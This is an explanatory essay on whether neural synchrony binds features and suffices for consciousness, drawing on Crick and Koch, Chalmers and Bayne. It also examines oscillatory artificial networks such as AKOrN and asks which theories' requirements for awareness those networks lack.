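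Bayne and Chalmers think there was still something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked sharp or hazy. If so, a scene can be unified in experience even when the brain cannot use all of its contents at once. They admit that people may instead have access to the whole grid until reporting destroys that access. But if their own reading is right, the limited store that lets people report a few letters does not unify the scene.

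### Why synchrony cannot do both jobs

The red square and the green circle appear as two objects in one experience. If synchrony united the experience, all four groups of neurons would fire in synchrony and the objects would merge, so the synchrony that separates the objects cannot also unite the experience.

Singer's suggestion that a constant phase difference could relate different contents avoids this difficulty, but it needs to specify how long the difference must stay constant. Suppose the square's neurons oscillate at 40 Hz and the circle's at 41 Hz. The phase difference between them changes by 360° every second, so their coherence *P*, measured over a second, is 0. Over a tenth of a second, the difference changes by only 36°, and *P* is about 0.98. Whether the square and the circle share an experience would therefore depend on which period counts. Coherence also cannot be enough by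 itself. If two people's brains both oscillated at exactly 40 Hz, they would be perfectly coherent, but nobody would conclude that the two people shared an experience. The groups of neurons would at least have to influence one another.

Alternatively, a slower rhythm might unite the scene. Suppose all four groups fire at 40 Hz in short bursts that recur five times a second, so that one slow cycle lasts 200 milliseconds. The circle's bursts start 12.5 milliseconds after the square's, which is 180° of the fast cycle but only 22.5° of the slow one. For two groups separated by an angle *d*, the order parameter *R* is cos(*d*/2), so "red" and "green" have an *R* of 0 in the fast rhythm and about 0.98 in the slow one. By nesting the rhythms this way, the brain could use the fast one to separate objects and the slow one to join them in a scene.

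This works only if the objects share a phase of the slow rhythm. In Crick and Koch's 1990 theory, attention selects objects one at a time. If it selected the square in the first half of each slow cycle and the circle in the second half, their bursts would be 100 milliseconds apart, which is 180° of the slow cycle, so *R* would be 0 for the slow rhythm too. Newman and Grace's gate, which may run below 10 Hz, doesn't obviously help either, because it is meant to select some representations and filter out others. Slow synchrony also cannot suffice for consciousness, since low-frequency phase-locking between distant areas increased when ketamine or dexmedetomidine caused unconsciousness. At most, a slow rhythm might unite contents that are conscious for some other reason.

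Researchers usually interpret local synchrony as binding features. In *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*, Varela and Thompson propose that precise phase-locking between distant brain regions integrates a whole moment of consciousness. They leave the roles of the different rhythms, from theta to gamma, to future research.

Their main evidence is an experiment with Mooney figures, black-and-white pictures that people easily see as faces when upright but usually find meaningless when upside down. When people saw a face, gamma phase-locking between distant electrodes increased between 200 and 260 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It then dropped far below its starting level, with a low at about 500 milliseconds, and rose again at about 700 milliseconds, when people pressed a button. The strength of gamma activity was similar whether or not they saw a face.

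These changes in synchrony match phenomenal unity poorly. People who saw no face still saw black and white shapes, presumably in one experience along with the rest of the room, so the early increase seems to track recognizing the face. Varela and Thompson suggest that the drop separates one moment of consciousness from the next. But if long-range phase-locking is what unites experience, people's experience should have lost its unity during the drop, and there is no sign that it did. Varela and Thompson acknowledge that the evidence from human brains is only correlational.

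Prinz also treats the two kinds of unity as different problems. According to *Consciousness Online*, a summary of his view, he thinks attention may unite conscious experience and the brain may implement attention through synchrony. In his example, a yellow taxi appears against a background of other objects. If attention united that scene by synchronizing all the neurons that represent it, it would also merge the taxi with its background, so Prinz, like Singer, needs a second timing relation.

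Bayne avoids the conflict by denying that experiences start out separate and have to be joined. He holds that whatever makes contents conscious makes them conscious as parts of one overall state, and he finds loops between the thalamus and the cortex the most promising mechanism. He argues that if a separate mechanism united experiences, it should sometimes fail and leave patients with disconnected fragments of experience, and he knows of no disorder in which this happens. That evidence is limited, because patients with disconnected experiences might not be able to report the disconnection.

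If Bayne is right, synchrony needs only to bind features, and the two-object problem disappears. But then binding an object's features isn't enough to make someone conscious of it. Bayne distinguishes the neural activity that gives an experience its particular content from the activity that all of a person's experiences share, and he thinks an experience requires both. Activity in area MT may account for the motion in an experience of motion, but nobody would expect a slice of MT in a bottle to see anything, even with current running through it. Likewise, synchrony that binds red to square would explain why an experience is of a red square, but only if the brain is already doing whatever makes experience possible.

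### Why should these oscillations come with experience?

Chalmers (1995) makes the best-known objection to the 40 Hz proposal in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He supposes that neuroscientists have worked out how oscillations bind information and store it in working memory, which is nearly everything the proposal's supporters hoped to show. This would explain how the brain performs two functions, but Chalmers argues that it would not explain why experience accompanies either of them.

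Chalmers compares explaining experience with explaining genes. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so someone who accepts that DNA does this but asks why DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word. Someone who accepts that the brain binds and stores information can still ask why this is accompanied by experience without making such a mistake. Chalmers calls the question of why physical processes give rise to experience the hard problem of consciousness.

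The objection is especially strong against Crick and Koch, because they link the oscillations to experience only through binding and storage. Learning that oscillations carry out these processes does not help if nobody knows why the processes should produce experience. If somebody did know, Chalmers says, the details of the oscillations would be "just the icing on the cake". *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness* similarly concludes that synchrony and attention might sort out which features go together but could hardly explain their unity in visual consciousness.

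Chalmers doubts that Crick and Koch meant to solve the hard problem. He quotes a magazine interview from November 1992 in which Koch proposed to set subjective feelings aside, since they might have no scientific solution, and to study "visual awareness". Koch's example was a man looking at a cappuccino who can say what it is and reach for it. By "awareness" Koch meant this ability to respond meaningfully, which is a function in Chalmers's sense. Yet in his lecture that March, Koch had said that a person feels pain if the synchronized neurons belong to the pain system. A theory of meaningful responses supports that claim only with a further premise connecting the responses with feelings.

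Martin Kurthen objects, as Engel and colleagues summarize his view, that experimenters have no access to a subject's experience except through behaviour, including speech. In the rivalry experiment, for example, the researchers inferred what the cats saw from their eye movements. A human subject who says "I saw the word" provides better evidence, but the report is still behaviour. Kurthen concludes that such experiments can help to explain conscious behaviour but not consciousness itself.

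Kurthen's objection applies to every theory of consciousness that relies on experiments, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival to synchrony. It does show that researchers who infer that synchrony accompanies seeing from the fact that it accompanies reports of seeing must assume a rule like Chalmers's bridging principles, because the experiment cannot supply one.

### Three replies

Engel and colleagues largely accept Kurthen's point, and even suggest that researchers should perhaps speak of neural correlates of conscious behaviour rather than of consciousness. This does little to weaken their own position, since they claim at most that synchrony is necessary, but it leaves anyone who thinks synchrony is sufficient without a reply to Kurthen.

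They also raise the possibility that nothing is left over to explain. Some philosophers doubt that any facts about experience could be known only to the subject, and Daniel Dennett argues against strictly private qualities of experience. On a functionalist view, an experience is a state that plays a certain role, such as letting a person recognize, remember and describe what is in front of her. A complete theory of conscious behaviour would then also be a theory of consciousness. Functionalists can point out that people once doubted that physical processes could account for life. Chalmers replies that those people doubted whether a mechanism could do what living things do, such as adapt and reproduce, and that the doubt ended when biologists found the mechanisms. He grants that mechanisms can perform all the functions associated with consciousness, and asks why experience accompanies those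 functions.

Functionalism, even if true, gives little support to the claim that binding suffices for consciousness. Functionalists hold that a state is conscious because of the role it plays, so explaining the whole role would explain the experience. Any mechanism that played the role would do equally well, including one that used firing rates, and synchrony would suffice only if it played the whole role. Binding red to square is a small part of that role, since a brain could bind the two and never use the result in speech, memory or deliberate action. Explaining binding would therefore leave the rest of the role unexplained.

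The third reply is that science should find the correlates first and leave the explanation for later. Chalmers calls this strategy reasonable but incomplete. Revonsuo offers an encouraging precedent from biology. Researchers disagreed about whether respiration took place in the lungs, the blood or individual cells, and they had to settle on the cell before they could identify the chemistry inside it. Similarly, researchers may have to identify the brain process that produces experience before they can see why it does. The comparison is limited because respiration is a function, and a mechanism can fully explain it. Engel and colleagues add, following Kurthen, that people's intuitions about what experience is may change as the science develops, which may make the gap less conspicuous.

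Revonsuo's stereogram experiment also casts doubt on whether synchrony is the right process, because the increase in gamma activity did not last once people saw the shape. He argues that the neural state directly underlying visual experience must differ between seeing meaningless dots and seeing a solid shape, because the two experiences are radically different. If synchrony only helps to build that state, an explanation of experience would have to start from the state itself, and Revonsuo does not claim to know what it is.

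### Is there a binding problem about experience at all?

A more radical response is that no binding mechanism is needed to explain the unity of an experienced object. The neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, whom Bayne quotes, argues that the brain would need to join features together only if an inner observer were watching the result. The brain contains no such observer, so colour and shape can remain in different places and nothing has to reassemble them.

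Bayne replies that the problem remains without the observer, because the brain still has to make features act as a unit in thought and behaviour. He is right, but this is a problem about how the brain uses information. Kinsbourne could accept it and still deny that there is a second problem of turning the combined information into a unified experience.

*Feature Binding and Object Perception* questions the idea of a "feature" and denies that awareness of a unified object raises the usual feature binding problem. That problem assumes that perception starts with separate features, such as a colour and a shape, and has to join them before anyone can be aware of an object. The paper suggests that there are at least as many binding mechanisms as ways of interacting with an object, so no single mechanism makes us aware of objects.

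Evidence from patients offers some support for the view that binding involves many mechanisms. Revonsuo describes people who see the eyes, nose and mouth of a face clearly but cannot see them as a whole face, and others who see objects but cannot see them move. In Bálint's syndrome, a patient may recognize a butterfly but be unable to point to it. These abilities can fail separately, so a single binding process probably does not produce them all. However, the patients' difficulties also suggest that the brain does have to put objects together, whatever we call that process.

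Revonsuo and Newman consider Dennett's stronger claim that the unity of consciousness is an illusion. If it is, there is no real unity for binding to explain. They answer that we would still have to explain why experience seems unified, which may be nearly as hard as explaining real unity.

Synchrony attracted attention partly because it seemed able to solve two binding problems together, one about neurons and one about experience. If experience raises no binding problem of its own, synchrony loses much of its appeal as a theory of consciousness. It might still bind features, but that would no longer be a reason to connect it with experience.

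### Could binding suffice anyway?

Binding could suffice for awareness even if nobody can explain why. Chalmers himself thinks that basic laws of nature connect physical processes with experience. He takes physics as his model. When nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental. Similarly, there might be a law that whenever a brain binds an object's features by synchrony, the person or animal experiences the object. We can imagine a brain that binds features without experiencing anything, but that does not show that such a brain exists, just as imagining charged particles that do not attract or repel one another does not show that any exist.

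But a law about synchrony would be a strange fundamental law. Chalmers expects fundamental laws to be simple, and this one would have to specify a range of frequencies and a tolerance of a few milliseconds. Such a regularity seems more likely to follow from a more general law, perhaps about how a system uses information. Synchrony would then suffice for awareness only in systems that also met the general law's conditions.

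The gap therefore removes one reason to believe that binding suffices for consciousness, though it does not refute the claim. If we understood why binding had to produce experience, we could conclude that the patient whose brain paired a colour with the right word must have experienced the pairing, even though he could not report it. We would then attribute his failure to report it to a problem with his memory or speech. Without such an explanation, we cannot assume this in advance, and we have to judge each apparent case of binding without awareness on its own evidence.

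## How does an artificial network bind features by synchrony?

Engel and colleagues wanted a decisive experiment that would abolish synchrony and nothing else. This is much easier in an artificial neural network than in an animal, because researchers write the rule that synchronizes the units and can remove it. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) describes AKOrN, one of the most thoroughly tested oscillatory networks, whose units bind features by aligning with one another.

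### The Kuramoto equation

AKOrN adapts a model of synchronization that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published in 1975. Each oscillator *i* has a phase θᵢ, which changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency, the speed at which it would run by itself. The sum is the total influence of the other oscillators. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly oscillator *j* affects oscillator *i*. A positive coupling pulls *i* towards the phase of *j*, and a negative one pushes it away.

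A computer applies the equation in small steps. For example, two oscillators with equal natural frequencies might start at 0° and 60°, with a coupling of 1 in both directions and a step size of 0.1. Their natural frequency turns both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Since sin 60° ≈ 0.866, the first oscillator moves forward by 0.1 × 0.866 ≈ 0.087 radians, or about 5°, and the second moves back by the same amount. The gap shrinks to about 50° after this step, about 41° after the next, and about 11° after eight steps. With a coupling of −1, the first step would widen the gap to about 70°, and the oscillators would end up 180° apart.

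To represent a red square beside a green circle, the network needs both attracting and repelling couplings. If "red" and "square" attract each other, "green" and "circle" attract each other, and all the other pairs repel, the four oscillators settle into two synchronized pairs 180° apart, as the temporal binding hypothesis requires. But the same couplings would still pair "red" with "square" if the scene contained a green square and a red circle. The equation synchronizes whichever features the couplings favour, so something else has to set the couplings to suit the scene. Shadlen and Movshon had raised the same objection about the brain.

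### From phases to arrows

AKOrN replaces each phase with an arrow of length 1, written **x**ᵢ, like the arrows used to calculate *R*. Those had two dimensions, but Miyato and colleagues mostly used four for finding objects, so the arrow's tip lies on a higher-dimensional sphere and no single angle describes its direction. At each step, the network replaces **x**ᵢ with

normalize[**x**ᵢ + γ(Ωᵢ**x**ᵢ + Proj(**c**ᵢ + Σⱼ **J**ᵢⱼ**x**ⱼ))].

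The term Ωᵢ**x**ᵢ rotates the arrow, as the natural frequency did. The input from the image, **c**ᵢ, pulls the arrow in a fixed direction, and the other arrows pull or push it through the couplings **J**ᵢⱼ. "Proj" removes the part of this combined push that would only lengthen or shorten the arrow. The step size is γ, and "normalize" restores the arrow's length to 1.

The two oscillators from the earlier example are now the arrows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). The second pushes the first by (0.5, 0.866), and the projection reduces this push to (0, 0.866). Adding a tenth of that to the first arrow gives (1, 0.087), which points about 5° from the original direction. With no input, then, the new rule gives almost the same result as the old one.

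The network divides an image into square patches and gives each patch its own set of oscillators. For one dataset, it used 256 patches with 64 oscillators each. Miyato and colleagues tried two kinds of coupling. Convolution couples nearby patches with fixed weights. Attention, the mechanism behind most current language models, recalculates how strongly each patch influences every other one from the current state of the oscillators, so the same learned weights can produce different couplings for different scenes.

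### How the network learns, and how researchers find the objects

Miyato and colleagues train the network with a method called SimCLR, which presents two altered versions of each image, for example with different cropping and colours. Training adjusts the couplings, rotations and step size so that the network gives similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Training uses no information about where the objects are, so any grouping into objects is a by-product.

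After the last step, a readout stage adds the arrows, using learned weights, and measures the length of the sum. If every weight is 1, this length is the order parameter *R* multiplied by the number of arrows. The network is therefore designed so that alignment affects later stages, whereas critics doubt that neurons in the cortex can detect such alignment.

A separate program then finds the objects. It starts with each patch as its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until it reaches a number the researchers chose, such as 11 for some datasets and 4 for others. Because the program compares the readouts rather than the arrows themselves, a good score shows that the readouts distinguish the objects, but is only indirect evidence that the oscillators for each object are aligned.

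### How well AKOrN finds objects

Miyato and colleagues mainly used two scores. The foreground adjusted Rand index measures how well the groups match the true objects, ignoring the background. It is 0 for random grouping and 100 for a perfect match. Mean best overlap divides the area that a group and an object share by the total area they cover. For example, a group that covers 80 pixels of a 100-pixel object and 20 pixels outside it scores 80/120, or 67 percent.

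The table gives Rand scores on four sets of computer-generated images. The second column shows a network of similar size that repeats ordinary attention without Kuramoto updates. The third shows AKOrN run on slightly shifted copies of each image to get finer outlines. The last column shows slot-based models, which use no phases. They give each object a separate set of numbers, called a slot, and the slots compete for parts of the image.

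| Images | AKOrN | Similar network without oscillators | AKOrN with shifted copies | Slot-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes (block shapes) | 88.6 | 85.8 | 93.1 | 99.5 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 78.3 | 68.1 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| CLEVR (simple solid objects) | 91.0 | 82.5 | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| CLEVRTex (textured objects and backgrounds) | 80.5 | 76.3 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

AKOrN beat the similar network on all four datasets, by 3 to 10 points. It needed only 8 updates on the first three and 16, in two blocks of 8, on CLEVRTex. A larger version reached 88.5 on CLEVRTex. The slot-based models in the table scored higher, although many others did worse than AKOrN on CLEVRTex. Convolution was much less effective than attention, scoring 59.0 on CLEVR.

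For photographs, Miyato and colleagues trained the network on about 1.3 million images from the ImageNet collection and tested it on two other collections without further training. This version made 12 updates in three blocks. On PascalVOC, its mean best overlap with individual objects was 52.0 percent, compared with 47.2 for DINO, a widely used network without oscillators, and 50.4 for the best slot-based model in the comparison. On COCO, which has harder scenes, AKOrN scored 31.3, DINO 29.4 and the best slot-based model 35.0. These results are good for a synchrony model, since earlier ones had struggled with photographs, but an overlap of 31 percent is far from a clean outline.

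Miyato and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Replacing the Kuramoto update with an ordinary one, by dropping both the projection and the normalization, lowered the CLEVRTex score from 80.5 to 66.2. Dropping only the projection lowered it to 79.0, so normalization, which keeps every arrow the same length, seems to account for much of the benefit. The version with two-dimensional arrows, which is closest to Kuramoto's original model and to neurons with a single phase, scored only 44.6.

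Rotation, which makes the units oscillate, may matter less than their alignment with one another. The researchers also trained AKOrN to solve Sudoku puzzles. On puzzles harder than those in training, it solved 51.7 percent in a single attempt with rotation and 49.6 percent without. Rotation did help when they ran the network many times on each puzzle and chose among its answers.

AKOrN groups patches of an image, and it has information about where each patch is. This is more like joining the parts of a long bar than pairing "red" with "square" in the example with four groups of neurons, where neither feature has a position. AKOrN sometimes fails to separate overlapping objects, and it does worse when objects and backgrounds have similar textures. Its arrows always have length 1, so an oscillator cannot indicate that a feature is absent. Miyato and colleagues expect this to make the network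 poor at tasks that require remembering whether something occurred.

### Other oscillatory networks

*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) describes KomplexNet, a network that identifies handwritten digits in small images containing two or more of them. Each unit has an amplitude, which shows how strongly a feature is present, and a phase, which shows which object the feature belongs to.

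KomplexNet applies the Kuramoto equation in its first layer, and later layers weaken inputs that are out of phase. Before any further processing, two inputs of size 1 produce a response of 2 if they are in phase and 1 if they are in opposite phases. The phases therefore affect how the network classifies the digits, and no separate program is needed to use them.

Unlike AKOrN, KomplexNet learns its couplings from masks that mark which pixels belong to which digit. Training rewards phases that agree within each digit and cancel out between digits, so that *R* is close to 1 for each digit and close to 0 overall. A 9 can have different phases in different images, so the phase does not identify the numeral.

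KomplexNet overtook a similar network without phases after about seven updates when the two digits were separate. On overlapping or noisy digits, it was 10 to 15 percent more accurate. It also outperformed a version with random phases, which suggests that the benefit came from organizing the phases, not just having them. A network trained on two digits could form a third phase group when shown three. However, accuracy fell quickly as the number of digits rose towards nine, and the network had only a few layers.

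Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, use oscillators to change what an associative memory remembers. An associative memory is a network that settles from a starting pattern into a stored one. The model's ordinary units represent how strongly neurons fire, and its oscillators represent when they fire. In one version, the alignment of two oscillators multiplies the connection between the corresponding ordinary units, so the connection has no effect when the oscillators are at right angles. This is much like von der Malsburg's idea that synchrony rapidly switches synapses on and off.

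To test a related version, Fanaskov and Oseledets trained the memory to recognize handwritten digits, froze its connections, and then swapped the labels for 0 and 1. The memory alone was right 76.3 percent of the time under the new labels, but with trained oscillators it reached 97.0 percent. When a second digit indicated whether to swap the labels, the best score was 93.6 percent. The oscillators changed how the memory responded without changing its connections. The "binding" in the paper's title refers to the connection between the two kinds of unit, and the experiments did not test whether the model could group the features of objects.

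### Results from 2026

The closest recent model to the original hypothesis is a network of spiking units in *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026). When the network was shown two squares, the units for each square synchronized almost perfectly, and the two groups settled into opposite phases. The test was easy, though, because the squares differed in brightness and the model used this difference to separate them.

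*OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports better object discovery than AKOrN on images with two to four simple shapes. Its network scored 83.3 on the Rand index, compared with 71.3 for AKOrN. It also represents the hidden parts of overlapping shapes, which earlier synchrony models had trouble doing.

OrthoRF gives each feature a length and a direction, and training pushes the directions for different objects 90° apart, so each object has its own axis. This removes the need for a clustering program, but the network must have an axis for every object. OrthoRF is a synchrony model only in a loose sense, because nothing in it oscillates and it has no Kuramoto updates. Its directions simply represent which features belong together. Touska and colleagues tested it on simple shapes, handwritten digits and synthetic microscope images, and left colour and realistic scenes to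 future work.

Other researchers use synchrony to control how parts of a network communicate. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds the synchronization step into a language model's attention. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) divides a network called SyncNet into modules that exchange messages. A message arrives at full strength if the two modules are in phase, has no effect if their phases are 90 degrees apart, and counts negatively if they are 180 degrees apart.

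Willems and colleagues tested SyncNet with questions such as whether one object is to the left of another, using pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training questions. When training had included the fewest pairings, SyncNet beat every other model they compared by at least 5.1 percentage points. Preventing the phases from changing in the trained network reduced its performance as much as removing phase-based communication. But when they trained a new version that directed messages by content instead of phase, it performed as well as the original. They conclude that the benefit probably came from dividing the network into modules.

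Fixing the phases showed that this network had come to rely on them, but retraining showed that a network could do the task without them. Engel and colleagues' decisive experiment would be like fixing the phases. Even if abolishing synchrony ruined an animal's ability to bind features, it would not show that every possible system needs synchrony to bind them.

### Binding without oscillations

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches linked by attention, have no oscillators. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested whether one of them, DINOv2-Large, represents which colour belongs to which shape. Each test image contained 18 of the 36 possible combinations of six colours and six shapes. There are about 9 billion ways to choose 18 of them, so someone who knew only which colours and shapes were present would still lack about 33 bits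 of information about how they were paired.

Huang and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to work out from the transformer's internal activity which objects were present. A probe given the activity for all the patches recovered 94 percent of the missing information about the pairings, while the best probe given only the vector that summarizes the whole image recovered 42 percent.

The higher figure is probably largely due to position. The objects did not overlap, and the successful probe usually picked out the patch containing the relevant object, so it could read the colour and shape from the same place. This is much harder with the summary vector. Much of the pairing information in that vector was in products of colour and shape signals, which is closer to having a detector for each combination than to labelling features by timing. In a separate test, pairing information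 fell as objects hid more of one another. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the transformer uses it.

Even with these limits, the transformer represents many pairings of colour and shape without any phases to align. Binding is a function, and synchrony is only one mechanism that might perform it. Synchrony without binding is easier to produce than binding without synchrony. The two oscillators that moved from 60° to 50° apart were synchronizing, but they bound nothing because neither represented a feature.

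## What would such a network still lack if its synchrony were genuine?

Even if AKOrN's units really oscillate, and really synchronize when they group the parts of an object, most synchrony theories wouldn't imply that AKOrN is aware of the object, because they also require things that AKOrN doesn't have. A theory on which synchrony suffices for awareness when it binds features would imply this, but only if the theory is meant to apply outside brains.

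### Sufficient under which conditions?

Claims about the neural correlates of consciousness usually carry a proviso, much as tuning a television to a channel is enough to bring up the programme only if the set is plugged in and working. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) points out that calling a neural state sufficient for an experience means that the experience accompanies the state throughout some range of cases, and that this range has to be specified.

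Most proposed correlates can't suffice for experience in every possible case, because a piece of brain kept active in a jar presumably wouldn't experience anything. Chalmers therefore defines a correlate as a minimal system whose state suffices for an experience under certain conditions, roughly those of a normally functioning brain. These conditions allow unusual visual input, such as the conflicting images used in binocular rivalry, and limited electrical stimulation, but exclude brain damage and other changes to the brain's architecture.

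He calls a correlate of this kind a core correlate. A total correlate would include everything the experience physically requires, so it would suffice for the experience wherever it occurred. It would be much larger than anything researchers have proposed, perhaps a skeleton of processes from many parts of the brain.

The claim about binding can likewise mean two things:

- In a normally functioning brain, binding features by synchrony suffices for awareness of them.
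- Anything that binds features by synchrony is aware of them.

The claim that binding by synchrony suffices for consciousness in normal brains could be true even if AKOrN experienced nothing. A defender who limits the claim to normal brains can also dismiss the hippocampal slice that oscillated at 40 Hz for hours. Only the claim that such binding suffices in any system implies that AKOrN is aware, and the evidence for synchrony comes entirely from brains.

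How much AKOrN lacks depends on what the background conditions contribute. Some of them just keep the brain running. Crick and Koch thought it misleading to say that consciousness depends on the midbrain arousal system, and compared that claim to treating the electrical supply as the characteristic part of a television. Singer takes a similar view in *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*. A network that is switched on and computing properly arguably has whatever an arousal system provides.

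Other background conditions allow the correlate to have effects. Chalmers imagines damage to an area that receives the correlate's output. The correlate might stay active but no longer influence speech, memory or action. He thinks the experience would quite plausibly disappear, because the correlate may support consciousness by making information available to the rest of the brain. AKOrN is much like this damaged brain, because its units can align perfectly but their alignment can influence hardly anything.

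However, a system with missing parts is not necessarily unconscious. As Fink (2016) notes in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, a correlate on Chalmers's widely accepted definition is sufficient but not necessary for an experience. Another kind of system might produce the experience differently. Most of the synchrony theories also include requirements for awareness. If those requirements apply to artificial networks too, AKOrN need only fail one of them for a theory to imply that it is unaware.

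### What AKOrN has and lacks

The table lists what each theory requires and whether AKOrN has it. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on how one interprets the requirement.

| Theory | Requirement | In AKOrN |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Ad hoc binding by synchrony | Partly present |
| | Serial attention | Absent |
| | Working memory | Absent |
| Competing coalitions, 2003 | Groups of units that sustain themselves and compete | Partly present |
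| | Effects on planning and action | Absent |
| Singer | Synchrony or coherence over long distances | Disputed |
| | Coordination of many different systems | Absent |
| Llinás | Resonance between specific and nonspecific loops | Absent |
| | Arousal | Disputed |
| Prinz | Intermediate-level representations | Partly present |
| | Availability to working memory | Absent |
| Grossberg | Resonance between features and learned categories | Absent |
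| | Sensory or emotional content | Disputed |
| Hunt and Schooler | Shared resonance | Disputed |

AKOrN does some ad hoc binding, since it can group the parts of objects unlike those it was trained on. Miyato and colleagues tested a large version on images with new shapes and materials, and it scored 87.7 on the Rand index, compared with 88.5 on images like those in training. But it groups patches of an image, whereas the 1990 theory is about joining features that different areas represent, such as the purple and the giraffe.

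AKOrN also has a mechanism called attention, but it differs from attention in the 1990 theory, which concentrates on one place in the scene and then moves to another, perhaps every 60 milliseconds. AKOrN computes attention from each of its 256 patches to all the patches simultaneously. It groups all the objects in an image at once and never selects one.

The network also lacks a working memory, which would retain information after the input is gone. Its units carry their directions over from one update to the next, and can do so for more updates than in training. When Miyato and colleagues let a trained network run for more updates on difficult Sudoku puzzles, the share it solved rose from 17 to 52 percent. But the puzzle remained available as input throughout.

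A defender could instead appeal to Crick and Koch's fleeting awareness, which needs only ready-made bindings and a short-lived visual store. AKOrN arguably has both while it is processing an image, but so do many other vision networks, with or without oscillators, so AKOrN's synchrony would have nothing to do with its awareness. Synchrony would also be irrelevant under Zeki and Bartels's theory, since any network with a layer that detects colours would qualify as conscious if the theory holds outside brains.

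The units in AKOrN do behave somewhat like the members of a coalition. Miyato and colleagues define an energy that is low when units point in the relative directions their couplings favor. For two units with a coupling of 1 and no input, it is −cos *d*, where *d* is the angle between their arrows, so it falls from −0.5 at 60° to −1 when they align. If the couplings are suitably symmetric, no update can raise the energy. The trained networks don't have such couplings, but their energy still tends to fall. A group of aligned units therefore tends to stay aligned, and groups that repel each other settle into different directions. But the groups for the red square and the green circle both survive, whereas rival coalitions in the brain are supposed to exclude each other when they need the same neurons.

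The larger gap is that AKOrN has no memories or plans for its groups to influence. A winning coalition of neurons that represents a hammer would also influence neurons involved in memories of hammers and in plans for hammering. According to the 2003 theory, these wider effects give the activity its meaning.

Singer's emphasis on long-range synchrony is hard to apply because distance means little in a network. If distance is the number of connections a signal must cross, every patch in AKOrN is one step from every other, and all 256 × 255 = 65,280 possible one-way connections are in use. Singer cites an estimate that only about 60 percent of the possible links between cortical areas exist, so by this measure AKOrN is better connected than the cortex. But AKOrN relates only one kind of content, the 256 pieces of a single picture. The all-encompassing representation Singer has in mind relates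 contents from different senses and from memory in a common format, and can then be stored and affect later behaviour.

According to Engel's summary, Llinás holds that arousal and awareness both require binding through interactions between specific and nonspecific loops. AKOrN lacks even the equivalent of a specific loop. Signals from the image influence the units in the first block, but the units don't affect those signals in return, so there is no resonance between them.

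Prinz's intermediate level of perception is a better fit, since AKOrN's groups correspond to objects seen from one side, with their parts in place. But its training rewards outputs that stay the same when someone crops or recolours the picture, which favours the more abstract representations that Prinz assigns to a later level. In either case, the network has no working memory to which the representations could be available.

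Grossberg's theory rules AKOrN out most clearly. Resonance, as he defines it, makes activity stronger, and AKOrN's arrows can't get any longer. AKOrN also has no stage at which a learned category, such as "square", sends back an expectation that may or may not match the input. It is harder to say whether AKOrN's units have sensory content. They respond to colours and textures, but if "sensory" means that the colour is felt, we would have to know whether AKOrN is conscious before we could apply the test.

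### How much experience would resonance give?

If its synchrony were genuine, AKOrN may lack nothing that Hunt and Schooler's theory requires. The theory is panpsychist, so it implies that the machine's materials already had some experience before anyone built the machine, and synchrony would only have to combine that experience.

The resonance that matters is mainly in electromagnetic fields, so units made of electrical circuits might have the right kind, while coupled pendulums governed by the same equation might not. This difference would matter even if both systems grouped every image identically.

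AKOrN's 16,384 units exchange information over only a handful of updates, so the network would presumably have more experience than a single unit and vastly less than a human. It also might not have a single, unified experience. The whole network would be one subject if sharing a frequency is enough to join its parts, but if the parts must also share a phase, each group would be a separate subject, one for the square and another for the circle.

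There is also no reason to expect the experience to be *of* a red square. Synchrony would combine whatever it is like to be the circuits, and the theory would have to explain why that should be related to the picture in front of the camera.

An ordinary computer chip is a difficult case for this approach. A clock signal synchronizes enormous numbers of transistors whatever program they are running, so a chip adding up a phone bill would seem at least as likely as AKOrN to have a combined experience. Hunt and Schooler could reply that a clock imposes its rhythm from outside, while AKOrN's units synchronize one another. That may be a real difference, but relying on it means that the direction of influence matters as well as the shared rhythm.

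### Adding attention and memory

The functions missing from the 1990 theory's list are not especially hard to build. Suppose an engineer extends AKOrN so that separate units represent colours and shapes, then shows it a red square beside a green circle.

The engineer starts by adding attention. A saliency map gives the square's location a score of 0.9 and the circle's 0.6. The locations suppress each other until only the square's remains active. Its activity switches on the couplings between the units that respond to the square, so "red" and "square" synchronize. After about 60 milliseconds, the network suppresses the square's score and attention moves to the circle. At 40 Hz, 60 milliseconds is only 2.4 cycles, so the units have to synchronize quickly. The network can now attend to objects one at a time, but it retains nothing about the square once attention moves on.

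The network would also lack short-term memory. Crick and Koch list three ways a brain might hold information for a few seconds. Synapses might temporarily change their strength, neurons might keep firing because of their own properties, or loops of neurons might keep one another firing. An engineer could imitate any of these.

Whenever "red" and "square" synchronize, the connection between them strengthens temporarily. After *t* seconds, the fraction of the added strength that remains is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ sets how slowly it fades. Crick and Koch mention synaptic changes with fading times of 300 milliseconds and of 7 seconds, and the engineer can include both. When τ is 7 seconds, 49 percent of the added strength remains after 5 seconds and 6 percent after 20, which is about right for working memory. When τ is 300 milliseconds, less than 4 percent remains after one second, which is closer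 to iconic memory.

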